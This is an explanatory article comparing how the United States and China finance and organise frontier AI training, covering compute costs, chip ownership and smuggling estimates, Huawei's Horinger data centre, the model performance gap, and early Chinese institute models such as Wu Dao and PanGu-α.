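# How China and the United States fund and organise frontier AI training, and what their rivalry means for safety

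## What does it take to train a frontier model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Most of the institutions that build large models are in the United States and China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, counts 50 notable models released by American institutions in 2025 and 30 by Chinese ones, followed by South Korea with 5. The computing for one frontier training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars and the machines cost billions, so who builds these models depends largely on who can pay. Companies, governments and universities contribute in both countries, but the proportions and routes differ.

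A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training means finding good values for them. In the main stage, pre-training, a computer feeds the model text, has it predict the next token (a word or part of a word), compares the prediction with the actual token, and adjusts the parameters to make the prediction slightly better. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Post-training then prepares the model for use, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process reinforces whatever led to success. The model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Researchers write these totals as powers of ten, such as 10²⁶ (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).

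Running a finished model for users is called inference. One answer takes very little computation compared with training, but the demand lasts as long as people use the model, and the same chips can usually do either job. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, split its computing in 2025 roughly evenly between inference and research and training combined. Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that bases such estimates on company disclosures, satellite images and building permits. Outsiders depend heavily on its work, and the *AI Index* takes its data on models from it.

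Both jobs run on accelerators, chips built for the parallel arithmetic that AI requires, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend. A single chip would need thousands of years to complete a frontier training run, so developers link many thousands of chips into a cluster, with a network fast enough for all of them to work on one model at once. Many clusters are housed by hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft that run very large data centres and rent out computing power. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.

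Accelerators differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia chip that went into mass use in 2023. Epoch AI's *Methodology* calculates it by adding up the chips' peak speeds, in operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and dividing by the H100's peak of 1.979 × 10¹⁵. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025; the next section divides this total by country. Denain and Wu (2026) note in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that Nvidia's H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower links between chips. Because the unit measures only peak speed, an H800 counts as a full H100-equivalent, although a cluster of H800s gets less training done.

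### From money to a finished run

Four quantities determine how much training a cluster delivers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds of running

Take 100,000 chips of the H100 class, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Suppose the cluster achieves 40% of that peak and runs for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

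The peak in this example is the H100's speed on 16-bit numbers. Chips have about twice the peak speed on 8-bit numbers, which are less exact, and Epoch AI believes that most frontier runs now use them. The gain in practice is smaller. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports that in tests on Llama 3 405B, a large model from Meta, utilisation was about 54% with 16-bit numbers and 43% with 8-bit ones, which makes 8-bit training roughly 1.6 times as fast.

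Utilisation falls short of 100% mainly because chips spend time waiting for data, from memory or from one another. Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B, on 16,000 H100s, reached 41%, then dropped to 38% in a later phase with longer texts, which needed more traffic between machines. Engineers can recover some of this lost capacity. On one benchmark with 128 H100s, better software alone raised utilisation from 34% to 54% during 2024.

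Training runs also have a practical maximum length. The *AI Index* puts the longest runs of leading models at over 100 days, and Epoch AI finds that run length has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, because a developer that waits can start with better chips and methods. On the current trend, frontier developers will reach that limit around 2027, give or take about two years. They would then have to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

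The 100,000 H100 chips in the example would cost about $3.1 billion. Patel and Nishball, of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put the price of an H100 server at about $250,000 in August 2025 for a typical hyperscaler, including storage and networking. Each server holds eight chips, so the cost per chip is about $31,000.

The building is an additional cost. An H100 draws 700 watts, or perhaps 1.2 kilowatts with its share of the server and network, so the cluster needs around 120 megawatts before cooling. Epoch AI puts construction at $12 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, so the site adds about $1.5 billion, bringing the total to somewhere near $4.6 billion.

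Electricity costs little by comparison. Running at full load for 90 days, including cooling, costs about $25 million at the average American industrial price Epoch AI uses, 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour (2024). Getting that much power to one place is harder than paying for it, and gigawatt data centres take about two years to build.

The cluster can still be used after the run, so the cost of renting the same chips is a fairer price for the run alone. Running 100,000 chips for 90 days takes 216 million chip-hours. Denain and Wu assume $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, which gives $320 million to $650 million. Prices have since risen, and Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that chip-hours had become about 30% more expensive during the year.

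Training also requires engineers. If they raised utilisation in the example from 40% to 50%, the effect would equal adding 25,000 chips, worth nearly $800 million at the price above, which is why developers bid for such people. According to rough figures in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

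The final training run accounts for less than half of a developer's compute spending. Beforehand, the developer tests ideas at small scale, generates artificial training data, and trains models that it never releases. Some runs fail. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who calls such experiments essential before a company commits to a long and costly run, because a large run with the wrong recipe wastes money. The article suggests that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, may be an example. It had more pre-training data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

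Denain and Wu measured the share of spending on research and development compute that went to the final runs of released models at three companies. At OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, the share was 9.6%. For two much smaller Chinese developers, they used stock-market filings and found 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai. Final runs' share of computing operations would be larger, because experiments leave chips idle more often. At OpenAI's ratio, a company whose final runs cost as much as the example would spend some $3 billion to $7 billion on research and development compute.

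A company behind the frontier should be able to skip part of the search because it can see what worked for others. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's does not. With data from only three companies and wide error bars, we cannot tell whether the idea is right.

### Growth and the latest estimates

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026. The growth comes from longer runs and from more and better chips. The cost of training has risen more slowly, by 3.5 times a year, because a dollar has bought about 49% more computing each year since 2023. If the trend held, a run that costs $500 million today would have a successor costing about $6 billion in two years.

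The table gives estimates for some well-known models, all from Epoch AI. Most come from a list it compiled in mid-2025|

The figure for DeepSeek-R1 is from *Keeping up with the GPTs*, and the figure for Grok 4 is from Epoch AI's summary of its main findings.

| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 4 × 10²⁴ | Epoch AI's own estimate |
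| GPT-4 | OpenAI (US) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Chips and duration, low precision |
| Doubao-pro | ByteDance (China) | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Parameters and data, high precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Parameters and data, high precision |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI (US) | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores, low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic (US) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Comparison with related models, speculative |
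| Grok-3 | xAI (US) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Chips and duration, high precision |
| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | about 5 × 10²⁶ | Largest known run |

The estimates are best where developers publish details. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so Llama 3.1's 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens give a figure close to the one in the table. Where a company discloses nothing, Epoch AI works backwards from test scores. When tested on models of known size, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 are open-weight models, meaning anyone may download the trained parameters and run them. The developer pays for the training once, and other users pay only for inference.

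No reliable estimates exist for most closed models of 2026. The *AI Index* records that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their largest systems. Epoch AI acknowledged in May 2026 that its data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. The fivefold trend is therefore less certain for the latest models than for those of 2020 to 2024.

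Existing hardware gives a rough idea of how large a training run could be. The largest known data centre in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If the whole site were used for one run for 90 days, at the utilisation in the worked example, it could deliver nearly 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about nine times the figure for Grok 4. The practical maximum is lower because the site's owner, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), rents part of its capacity to other developers.

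A bigger final training run does not always mean a bigger development effort. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less compute in its final run than GPT-4.5, though its development as a whole probably used more.

### Who can pay, and how governments can help

In practice, companies pay for frontier training runs, though a state or university could. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 in the *AI Index*, 87 came from industry alone, 5 from industry and universities together, and 1 from a university alone. Companies also own most of the hardware. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* reports that most of the 500 AI supercomputers in an Epoch AI study are privately owned. A cluster like the one in the example would cost a university billions of dollars, not counting staff.

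Governments can build for themselves or help others to build. Industrial policy is government action meant to build up a chosen industry, through money, rules, land, power or purchases. The most direct form is a grant, which the recipient does not repay. A government can also buy equity, a share of a company, so that it gains if the company succeeds and may get a say in how it is run. A loan must be repaid, but it helps the borrower if the interest rate is below the market's or the lender is willing to wait longer for repayment. Cheap finance matters because the upfront costs are so large. The computing equipment for a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $26 billion. In Epoch AI's cost model, each dollar of that equipment costs the owner 24 cents a year, which covers both wear and the return that investors expect.

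Tax relief and cheap power both lower the owner's costs directly. Most American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. In the same model, the equipment costs $26 billion, so each percentage point of tax waived saves the owner $260 million at purchase. Electricity costs about $600 million a year, out of a total annual cost of $8.5 billion, so a government that halved the price of power would save the owner about $300 million a year. For an American hyperscaler, an ordinary sales-tax exemption can therefore be worth several years of half-price electricity. Cheap power is worth relatively more where electricity is more expensive or where older chips need more of it for the same work.

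Governments can also be customers. A contract for a model's services, or for time on a cluster, gives the developer future income that it can show lenders before the data centre is built. Regulation needs the least public money. A government can speed up permits and grid connections, or require its agencies and companies to buy from domestic suppliers. It can also use rules against another country's developers. Export controls, for example, restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to named countries or buyers, either by banning them or by requiring a licence.

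## How much computing power does each country have?

The United States has around three quarters of the world's AI computing power, and China has between 5% and 15%. Estimates for China vary this much mainly because they count different things. Some count the chips that Chinese companies own, some count the chips located in China, and some count all the computing power that Chinese developers can use, including what they rent abroad. If an American cloud company owns a chip in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese developer, the chip counts as American by the first method, Malaysian by the second and Chinese by the third.

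### Ownership and location

Counting by owner gives the lowest figure for China. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Chinese companies held just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Google alone held about 25%, or 5 million H100-equivalents. The five largest American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

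Epoch AI starts these estimates from chipmakers' sales and divides the chips among buyers using company accounts, analysts' research and press reports of large purchases. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, "China" means companies based in mainland China, not the Chinese government, and a rented chip counts towards the cloud company that owns it. The Chinese figure therefore leaves out foreign capacity that Chinese companies rent. It also leaves out smuggled chips.

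By the end of 2025, 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide, but not all were running yet because installation takes time. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were in operation if the delay is one quarter, and 12 million if it is two. A 5% share is therefore 1 million H100-equivalents if we count all those sold, or 800,000 if we count only those running after a one-quarter delay.

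Epoch AI's 2025 study of 500 AI supercomputers found that the United States had about 75% of their computing power and China about 15%. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives the same split for 2024, with 10% for everyone else. Epoch's data cover only systems that researchers could identify. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* used a later version of the data with 786 clusters, of which only 482 had both a confirmed location and a known speed. The United States had 77.6% of the computing power in those 482 clusters, and China had 10.8%.

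The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in this dataset as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. However, the dataset also misses many American chips, since hyperscalers run data centres that no public list covers, so China's true share could be higher or lower than the dataset's figure.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a newer method, which tracks chips across borders by combining customs records with figures for domestic production. The resulting dataset, released on 27 October 2026, shows 72% of AI computing power since 2022 ending up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes. This method does not rely on owners' disclosures, but customs records also have gaps. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI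 considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling. If smuggling is the explanation, Chinese customs data include some chips that are missing from the ownership data, which may be one reason why the import-based estimate of China's share is higher.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It uses two methods. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, concerning the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 90% of that. The paper then assumes that known cases make up between 10% and 80% of the total, with a central value of 25%, a guess that draws on detection rates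 for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second multiplies the number of dealers inside China by the volume each one handles.

The two methods gave median estimates of 530,000 and 700,000. Their agreement is only mildly reassuring, because each estimate's range spans roughly a factor of ten. Adding the combined median to the ownership data raises China's share from just over 5% to about 9%, close to the import figure. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of the computing power in China.

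Renting is even harder to measure, and current American rules generally allow it. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, with the low end more likely. It also cites an estimate of about 1 million from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) adds up every route by which Chinese developers get computing power and estimates the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. About 460,000 come from legal purchases from foreign chipmakers, about 450,000 from smuggling and 1 million from renting abroad, which leaves roughly 900,000 from Chinese-made chips. The total equals about 14% of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

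ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, published a day later, tried to check this total by working back from use:

- Serving users takes the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running without pause. If such chips work at 55% of capacity, China needs 431,000 of them.
- Training and research need another 128,000, for a working total of about 558,000.
- If only 20% of the national stock is at work at any moment, the stock is 558,000 ÷ 0.20, or 2.8 million.

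The close match with the first count depends on the 20% figure. The article's plausible range is 10% to 30%, which gives counts from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million.

The newest estimate, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, is higher, at 4.6 million H100-equivalents available to China in autumn 2026, including about 1 million in foreign cloud capacity. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on the study, adds a forecast of 8.8 million in 2027, with 2.8 million of it rented. The increase since ChinaTalk's count need not mean that China is catching up, because the world's stock is growing too. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's stock has doubled from 20 million H100-equivalents since the end of 2025, the 4.6 million available to China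 would be just under 12% of it.

| Estimate | Date | China's share or amount | Smuggled chips | Rented foreign capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip owners | End of 2025 | Just over 5% | No | No |
| Epoch AI, clusters | 2025 | About 15% of a partial sample | Only in known clusters | No |
| Epoch AI, chip imports | 2022 to October 2026 | About 10% | Where customs records show them | No |
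| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | 2.8 million H100-equivalents | Yes | Yes |
| Institute for Progress, via ServerNews | Autumn 2026 | 4.6 million H100-equivalents | Yes | Yes |

Chinese sources use a different unit, the exaflop, which is 10¹⁸ operations per second. *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа, cites an official of the China Center for Information Industry Development who put China's total for AI at 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026. Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports that the market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur projected nearly the same total for 2026, 2,576.5 exaflops.

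An H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so converting exaflops to H100-equivalents requires knowing which type of operation was measured. The official total equals 1.3 million H100-equivalents if it is measured in 8-bit operations and 2.6 million if it is measured in 16-bit ones. Only the second figure falls within ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million, which also includes capacity rented abroad. Both are well below the Institute for Progress estimate, which is 3.6 million excluding foreign cloud capacity.

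### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Chinese companies disclose little, so satellite images are one of the few ways to check what they have built. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, estimates that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, with 170 megawatts of computing equipment.

Epoch AI first uses the number and size of a building's cooling units to estimate how much power the equipment inside can draw, because almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish account of the study, gives 286 megawatts for four buildings, three of which were operating. Epoch AI multiplies such figures by about 76%, the reported share of server racks in use in the area. To judge whether a building is running, it looks for signs such as blurred colours on turning fans, water vapour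 above the towers and cars parked outside. It estimates which chips are inside from Huawei's sales, allowing for the delay before installation. The result is about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

Two independent measurements support the power estimate of 286 megawatts, which is based on the campus's cooling. The campus has a 304-megawatt substation and 230 megawatts of backup generators, both fairly close to that estimate. The estimate of the chips is weaker because satellite images can't show which model is in a rack.

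The site has grown from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August. Epoch AI expects 104,000 around the end of 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028. It also puts the capital cost at $6.4 billion, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. That matches the American costs for buildings and equipment in the previous section, so the figure probably comes from a standard cost model and is weak evidence of what Huawei paid.

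Epoch AI puts Horinger at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The earlier figure of 1.5 million would put Horinger's share closer to 5%. The gap between the two sites comes more from chips than from electricity. Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing per watt as those in Chinese data centres, so one with the same power supply would have about 40% of the capacity. American export controls are a large part of why China has fewer advanced chips.

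### What a single developer can use

Even the lowest national estimate, 800,000 H100-equivalents, is large compared with what a training run uses. The worked example in the previous section used 100,000 H100s for 90 days and delivered about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If one developer could use all 800,000 for a single run of the same length, it would get about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly five times the estimate for Grok 4.

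However, no Chinese developer has close to the whole stock. 24 часа reports that China has 52 AI computing centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each, and that different companies and local governments control them. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also develops models, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats the claim as unverified.

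American developers have far more computing power than Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 10% to 15% of the world's operating stock. That is more than all Chinese companies legally owned together. Anthropic probably had over 1 million and xAI between 600,000 and 700,000. The AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together may have used about 15% of the world total. These five developers are probably the best supplied in the world, yet they had less than half of the total. The rest went to uses such as recommending videos and advertisements, running open-weight models and serving smaller AI companies. Epoch AI regards these figures as more tentative than its data on ownership.

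xAI is a useful comparison for China. It trained the largest known model with a stock that, even at the end of 2025, was only about a third of what China had with smuggled chips included. A Chinese company could therefore in principle match it, but only by gathering a large part of the country's chips under one roof.

Many of those chips are not used for training. ChinaTalk estimates that serving users requires more than three times as many chips as training does, and that a large part of the national stock is idle or awaiting installation. New purchases often go to inference as well. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Hardwareluxx's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, though neither company has confirmed the plan. At Huawei's stated speeds, the cluster would equal about 80,000 H100-equivalents, the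 same as Horinger today, but DeepSeek reportedly does not intend to train large new models on it at first.

The chips also differ in what they do well. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American rules. It has fast memory but only about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the contemporary H200, so it is better suited to inference than to training. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which ChinaTalk counts as 224,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half of China's legal foreign purchases by that measure. A developer cannot easily combine H20s with Ascend chips in one training run, because the two need different software.

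Epoch AI expects Huawei's Ascend chips to deliver less computing power in practice than their H100-equivalent rating suggests, because Nvidia's software is far more mature. In July 2025, Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* described the Chinese alternatives as unstable and poorly documented, and predicted that Chinese developers would keep training on Western chips where they could get them.

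These differences help explain why the American lead is larger in computing power for training than in total computing power. The United States has about seven times as much computing power as China in total, according to Epoch AI's import data. The Institute for Progress estimates that it has about 16 times as much for training.

### Spending

Comparisons of spending often rely on private investment, where the American lead looks much larger. In 2025, investors put $285.9 billion into private AI companies in the United States and $12.4 billion into those in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. Heffernan (2026) repeats these figures from Stanford's *AI Index* in *United States vs China* and warns that government guidance funds complicate the comparison. These funds use state money to draw other capital into chosen industries.

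Private investment figures mostly measure what start-ups raise from investors, so they miss several of the main ways China pays for AI. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) lists state investment funds, including one of $8.2 billion for AI start-ups, subsidised computing and state-backed laboratories. That fund alone equals two thirds of the private investment recorded for 2025, although such funds pay out over several years. RAND also points to tens of billions of dollars from large technology companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which can pay for data centres from their own revenue.

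American hyperscalers do the same, so a fair comparison has to include company spending on both sides. Heffernan gives 2026 projections of $764 billion in capital expenditure for five American hyperscalers and $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. The ratio of American to Chinese spending falls to about 7.5 to 1, close to the ratio of computing power in the import data. Capital expenditure is the better guide to training capacity because it pays for the chips.

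The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that computing costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it otherwise would, because they cannot easily buy the most cost-effective chips. Engineers, however, cost less in China, at least if DeepSeek's salaries are typical.

### The gap between the best models

The difference in model performance is much smaller than the difference in computing power. On Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one, the leading American model in March 2026 was Claude Opus 4.6, with 1,503 points. The leading Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The *AI Index* reports this as a 2.7% gap, but the percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. On this type of scale, a 39-point lead means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. In February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1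 trailed by 5 points, that share was about 51%.

Arena measures which answers people prefer, and two models with similar scores can still differ on harder tasks. A joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, found it significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the latest American frontier models.

In autumn 2026, the Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese models were about 6.5 months behind American ones, using an Epoch AI index that combines results from many benchmarks. It calculated that a 16-fold advantage in training compute should have given the United States a lead of about 13 months. It attributes the difference largely to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. China rejects American accusations that its developers do this maliciously. The 6.5-month figure is more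 reliable because it comes from test results, while the 13-month figure depends on assumptions about how much extra compute improves a model.

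## What did China's government-backed research institutes build?

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed institute, and Tsinghua University released China's first large language model in December 2020, after training it for two weeks on 64 Nvidia chips. Companies now train the leading Chinese models, and BAAI has turned to shared software, datasets and specialised models.

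### Institutes with several backers

The Ministry of Science and Technology and the city of Beijing set up BAAI as a nonprofit in November 2018. According to VentureBeat, the city contributed 340 million yuan ($53.3 million) in 2018 and 2019. Xinhua's *Beijing to support 100 AI talents each year* (2019) describes a plan to support 100 scientists a year until 2021, each with more than 500,000 yuan a year. That is at least 50 million yuan a year, nearly a third of the city's average annual contribution.

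*Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023), a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers 26 large models that Chinese developers released between 2020 and 2022. It describes the field just after ChatGPT appeared. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) brought together scholars from Tsinghua, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with senior people from Baidu, Xiaomi and ByteDance. Two other institutes had a similar mix of backers and partners. The Zhejiang provincial government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba founded Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou in September 2017. Peng Cheng Laboratory opened in Shenzhen in March 2018, as part of the government's development plan for the region around Hong Kong and Guangzhou.

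Until then, the Chinese state had mostly paid for research through grants from the National Natural Science Foundation. Ding and Xiao suggest that the institutes may suit large models better because they pool money, staff and computing power from government, industry and universities.

### Wu Dao

BAAI's best-known project was Wu Dao, a family of models. Tang Jie, a computer science professor at Tsinghua and a vice-president of BAAI, led its team of more than 100 researchers from Tsinghua, Peking University, Renmin University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and other institutes. BAAI presented the first version, a set of four separate models, in March 2021. According to Synced, a technology publication, the language model Wen Yuan had 2.6 billion parameters, Wen Lan, which linked images to text, had 1 billion, and Wen Hui, which wrote poetry and answered questions, had 11.3 billion. The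 fourth, Wen Su, predicted the structure of biological molecules. OpenAI's GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, had 175 billion parameters.

Wu Dao 2.0 followed in June 2021, with a headline figure of 1.75 trillion parameters. BAAI said it had trained the system on both supercomputers and ordinary GPU clusters. BAAI also built the new version of Wen Yuan with Tsinghua and provided the computing for it. Alibaba worked with Tsinghua on M6, another model in the release.

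The data came from several partners too. BAAI's team assembled WuDaoCorpora, with 2.3 terabytes of cleaned Chinese text and 300 gigabytes of English. Researchers at Tsinghua and Alibaba built a second collection, with 1.9 terabytes of images and 292 gigabytes of text, and the new Wen Yuan drew on it. Feng's *US-China tech war* counts 22 partners at the launch, including Xiaomi, Meituan and the video company Kuaishou.

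So many contributors were hard to coordinate. In April 2022, a 200-page BAAI review of research on large models, with nearly 100 co-authors, turned out to contain more than ten plagiarised sections. Journalists suspected that senior researchers had handed the writing to graduate students, some of whom had as little as a week to finish a section.

### Why 1.75 trillion parameters did not make Wu Dao ten times GPT-3

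Press reports treated Wu Dao 2.0's 1.75 trillion parameters as a record. Feng's article said BAAI had surpassed OpenAI as well as Google, whose largest model had 1.6 trillion parameters. Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI* points out that Wu Dao 2.0 had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3. The ratio is correct, but it is a poor guide to how much training the model received or how capable it was.

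GPT-3 is a dense model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. Wu Dao 2.0 used a mixture of experts. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. The other experts do nothing for that token. A parameter costs computation only when it is in use, so the rule of six operations per parameter per token applies to the active parameters alone:

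training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A later model illustrates the difference. DeepSeek (2024) reports that DeepSeek-V3, the base for DeepSeek-R1, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and that its pre-training used 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 18 times too much. DeepSeek-V3 has a fifth as many active parameters as GPT-3, but it took about ten times the training compute because it processed roughly 50 times as many tokens.

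Alibaba's M6-10T, from October 2021, had 10 trillion parameters, 57 times as many as GPT-3. Alibaba trained it on 512 Nvidia V100 chips for ten days. Ding and Xiao give its training compute as 5.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, about one fifty-seventh of GPT-3's.

A model's training compute can be estimated from its active parameters and training tokens, but Ding and Xiao found no paper that clearly described the 1.75-trillion-parameter Wu Dao 2.0 model. They also note that Wu Dao 2.0 was a series of models, although press reports implied that one model could do everything from writing text to predicting proteins. Of the models in the series for which they give an estimate, the image generator CogView used the most training compute, at 2.7 × 10²² FLOP, which is less than a tenth of GPT-3's.

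The race to build models with more parameters faded in 2022, after the British laboratory DeepMind showed with its Chinchilla model that adding training data could matter as much as adding parameters.

### Chinese chips and a supercomputer

In April 2021, Peng Cheng Laboratory, Huawei, Peking University and the start-up Recurrent AI released PanGu-α, an early attempt to train a large model without Nvidia chips. The dense model had 207 billion parameters, more than GPT-3, and was trained on 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend 910 chips. The team stopped training the largest version after 40 billion tokens, compared with about 300 billion for GPT-3. Ding and Xiao take the early stop as evidence that computing power was short. Only 3 of the 26 models in their study explicitly did without Nvidia GPUs. Peng Cheng also contributed Ascend chips to the training of Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan later in 2021.

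BaGuaLu, a 2022 training system, ran on a supercomputer with Chinese Sunway processors. Researchers from Tsinghua, BAAI, Alibaba and Zhejiang Lab wrote software to spread a mixture-of-experts model over more than 37 million processor cores. *BAGUALU* (Ma, He and Qiu, 2022) reports that the system could train a model with 14.5 trillion parameters at more than 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that it was capable of training one with 174 trillion.

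Tom's Hardware's *China Builds Brain-Scale AI Model Using ExaFLOPS Supercomputer* soon reported the larger number, 174 trillion parameters, as the size of a model that scientists had trained. Ding and Xiao repeat this in one passage, but their table lists 14.5 trillion. At the reported speed, the machine could have matched GPT-3's training compute in under four days. However, BaGuaLu's main results concern speed and size, and Ding and Xiao list no total training compute for it.

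| Model | Date | Developers | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen Yuan 1.0 | December 2020 | BAAI, Tsinghua | 2.6 billion | 6.5 × 10²⁰ |
| PanGu-α | April 2021 | Huawei, Peng Cheng Laboratory, Peking University, Recurrent AI | 207 billion | 6.9 × 10²² |
| CogView | May 2021 | Tsinghua, Alibaba, BAAI | 4 billion | 2.7 × 10²² |
| Yuan 1.0 | October 2021 | Inspur | 245 billion | 3.5 × 10²³ |
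| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | December 2021 | Baidu, Peng Cheng Laboratory | 260 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| GLM-130B | August 2022 | Tsinghua, BAAI, Zhipu | 130 billion | 4.6 × 10²² (probably too low) |
| *For comparison:* GPT-3 | 2020 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| *For comparison:* DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | DeepSeek | 671 billion (37 billion active) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

All the figures except DeepSeek-V3's come from Ding and Xiao. Those for PanGu-α, Yuan 1.0, ERNIE 3.0 Titan and GPT-3 are converted from petaFLOP/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Ding and Xiao's table lists somewhat different totals for PanGu-α and Yuan 1.0. Its total for ERNIE 3.0 Titan is less than a seventh of the converted figure and doesn't fit the chips and days they report.

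One estimate of GLM-130B's training compute assumes 96 Nvidia A100 chips running for two months. With that much compute, the model would have been trained on only about 60 billion tokens, very few for its size. If the 96 were servers with eight chips each, training compute would be about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3's.

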